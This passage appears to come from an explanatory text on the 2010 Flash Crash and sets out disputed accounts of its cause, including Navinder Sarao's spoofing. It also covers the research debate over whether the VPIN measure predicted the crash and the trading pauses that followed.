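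The company that runs the futures exchange disputed the official account, objecting that the large order made up less than 9% of the volume while it was being filled, and that more than half of the selling took place as prices rose again. In 2015 American prosecutors also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed large orders without intending to fill them. He later pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016) that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the regulators' explanation fitted the data.

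Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (2011) that VPIN, a measure of how one-sided trading is, gave warning of it. Andersen and Bondarenko replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that VPIN peaked only after the crash and predicted sudden price swings poorly. The five-second pause did not depend on anyone predicting the crash. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far within a few minutes.
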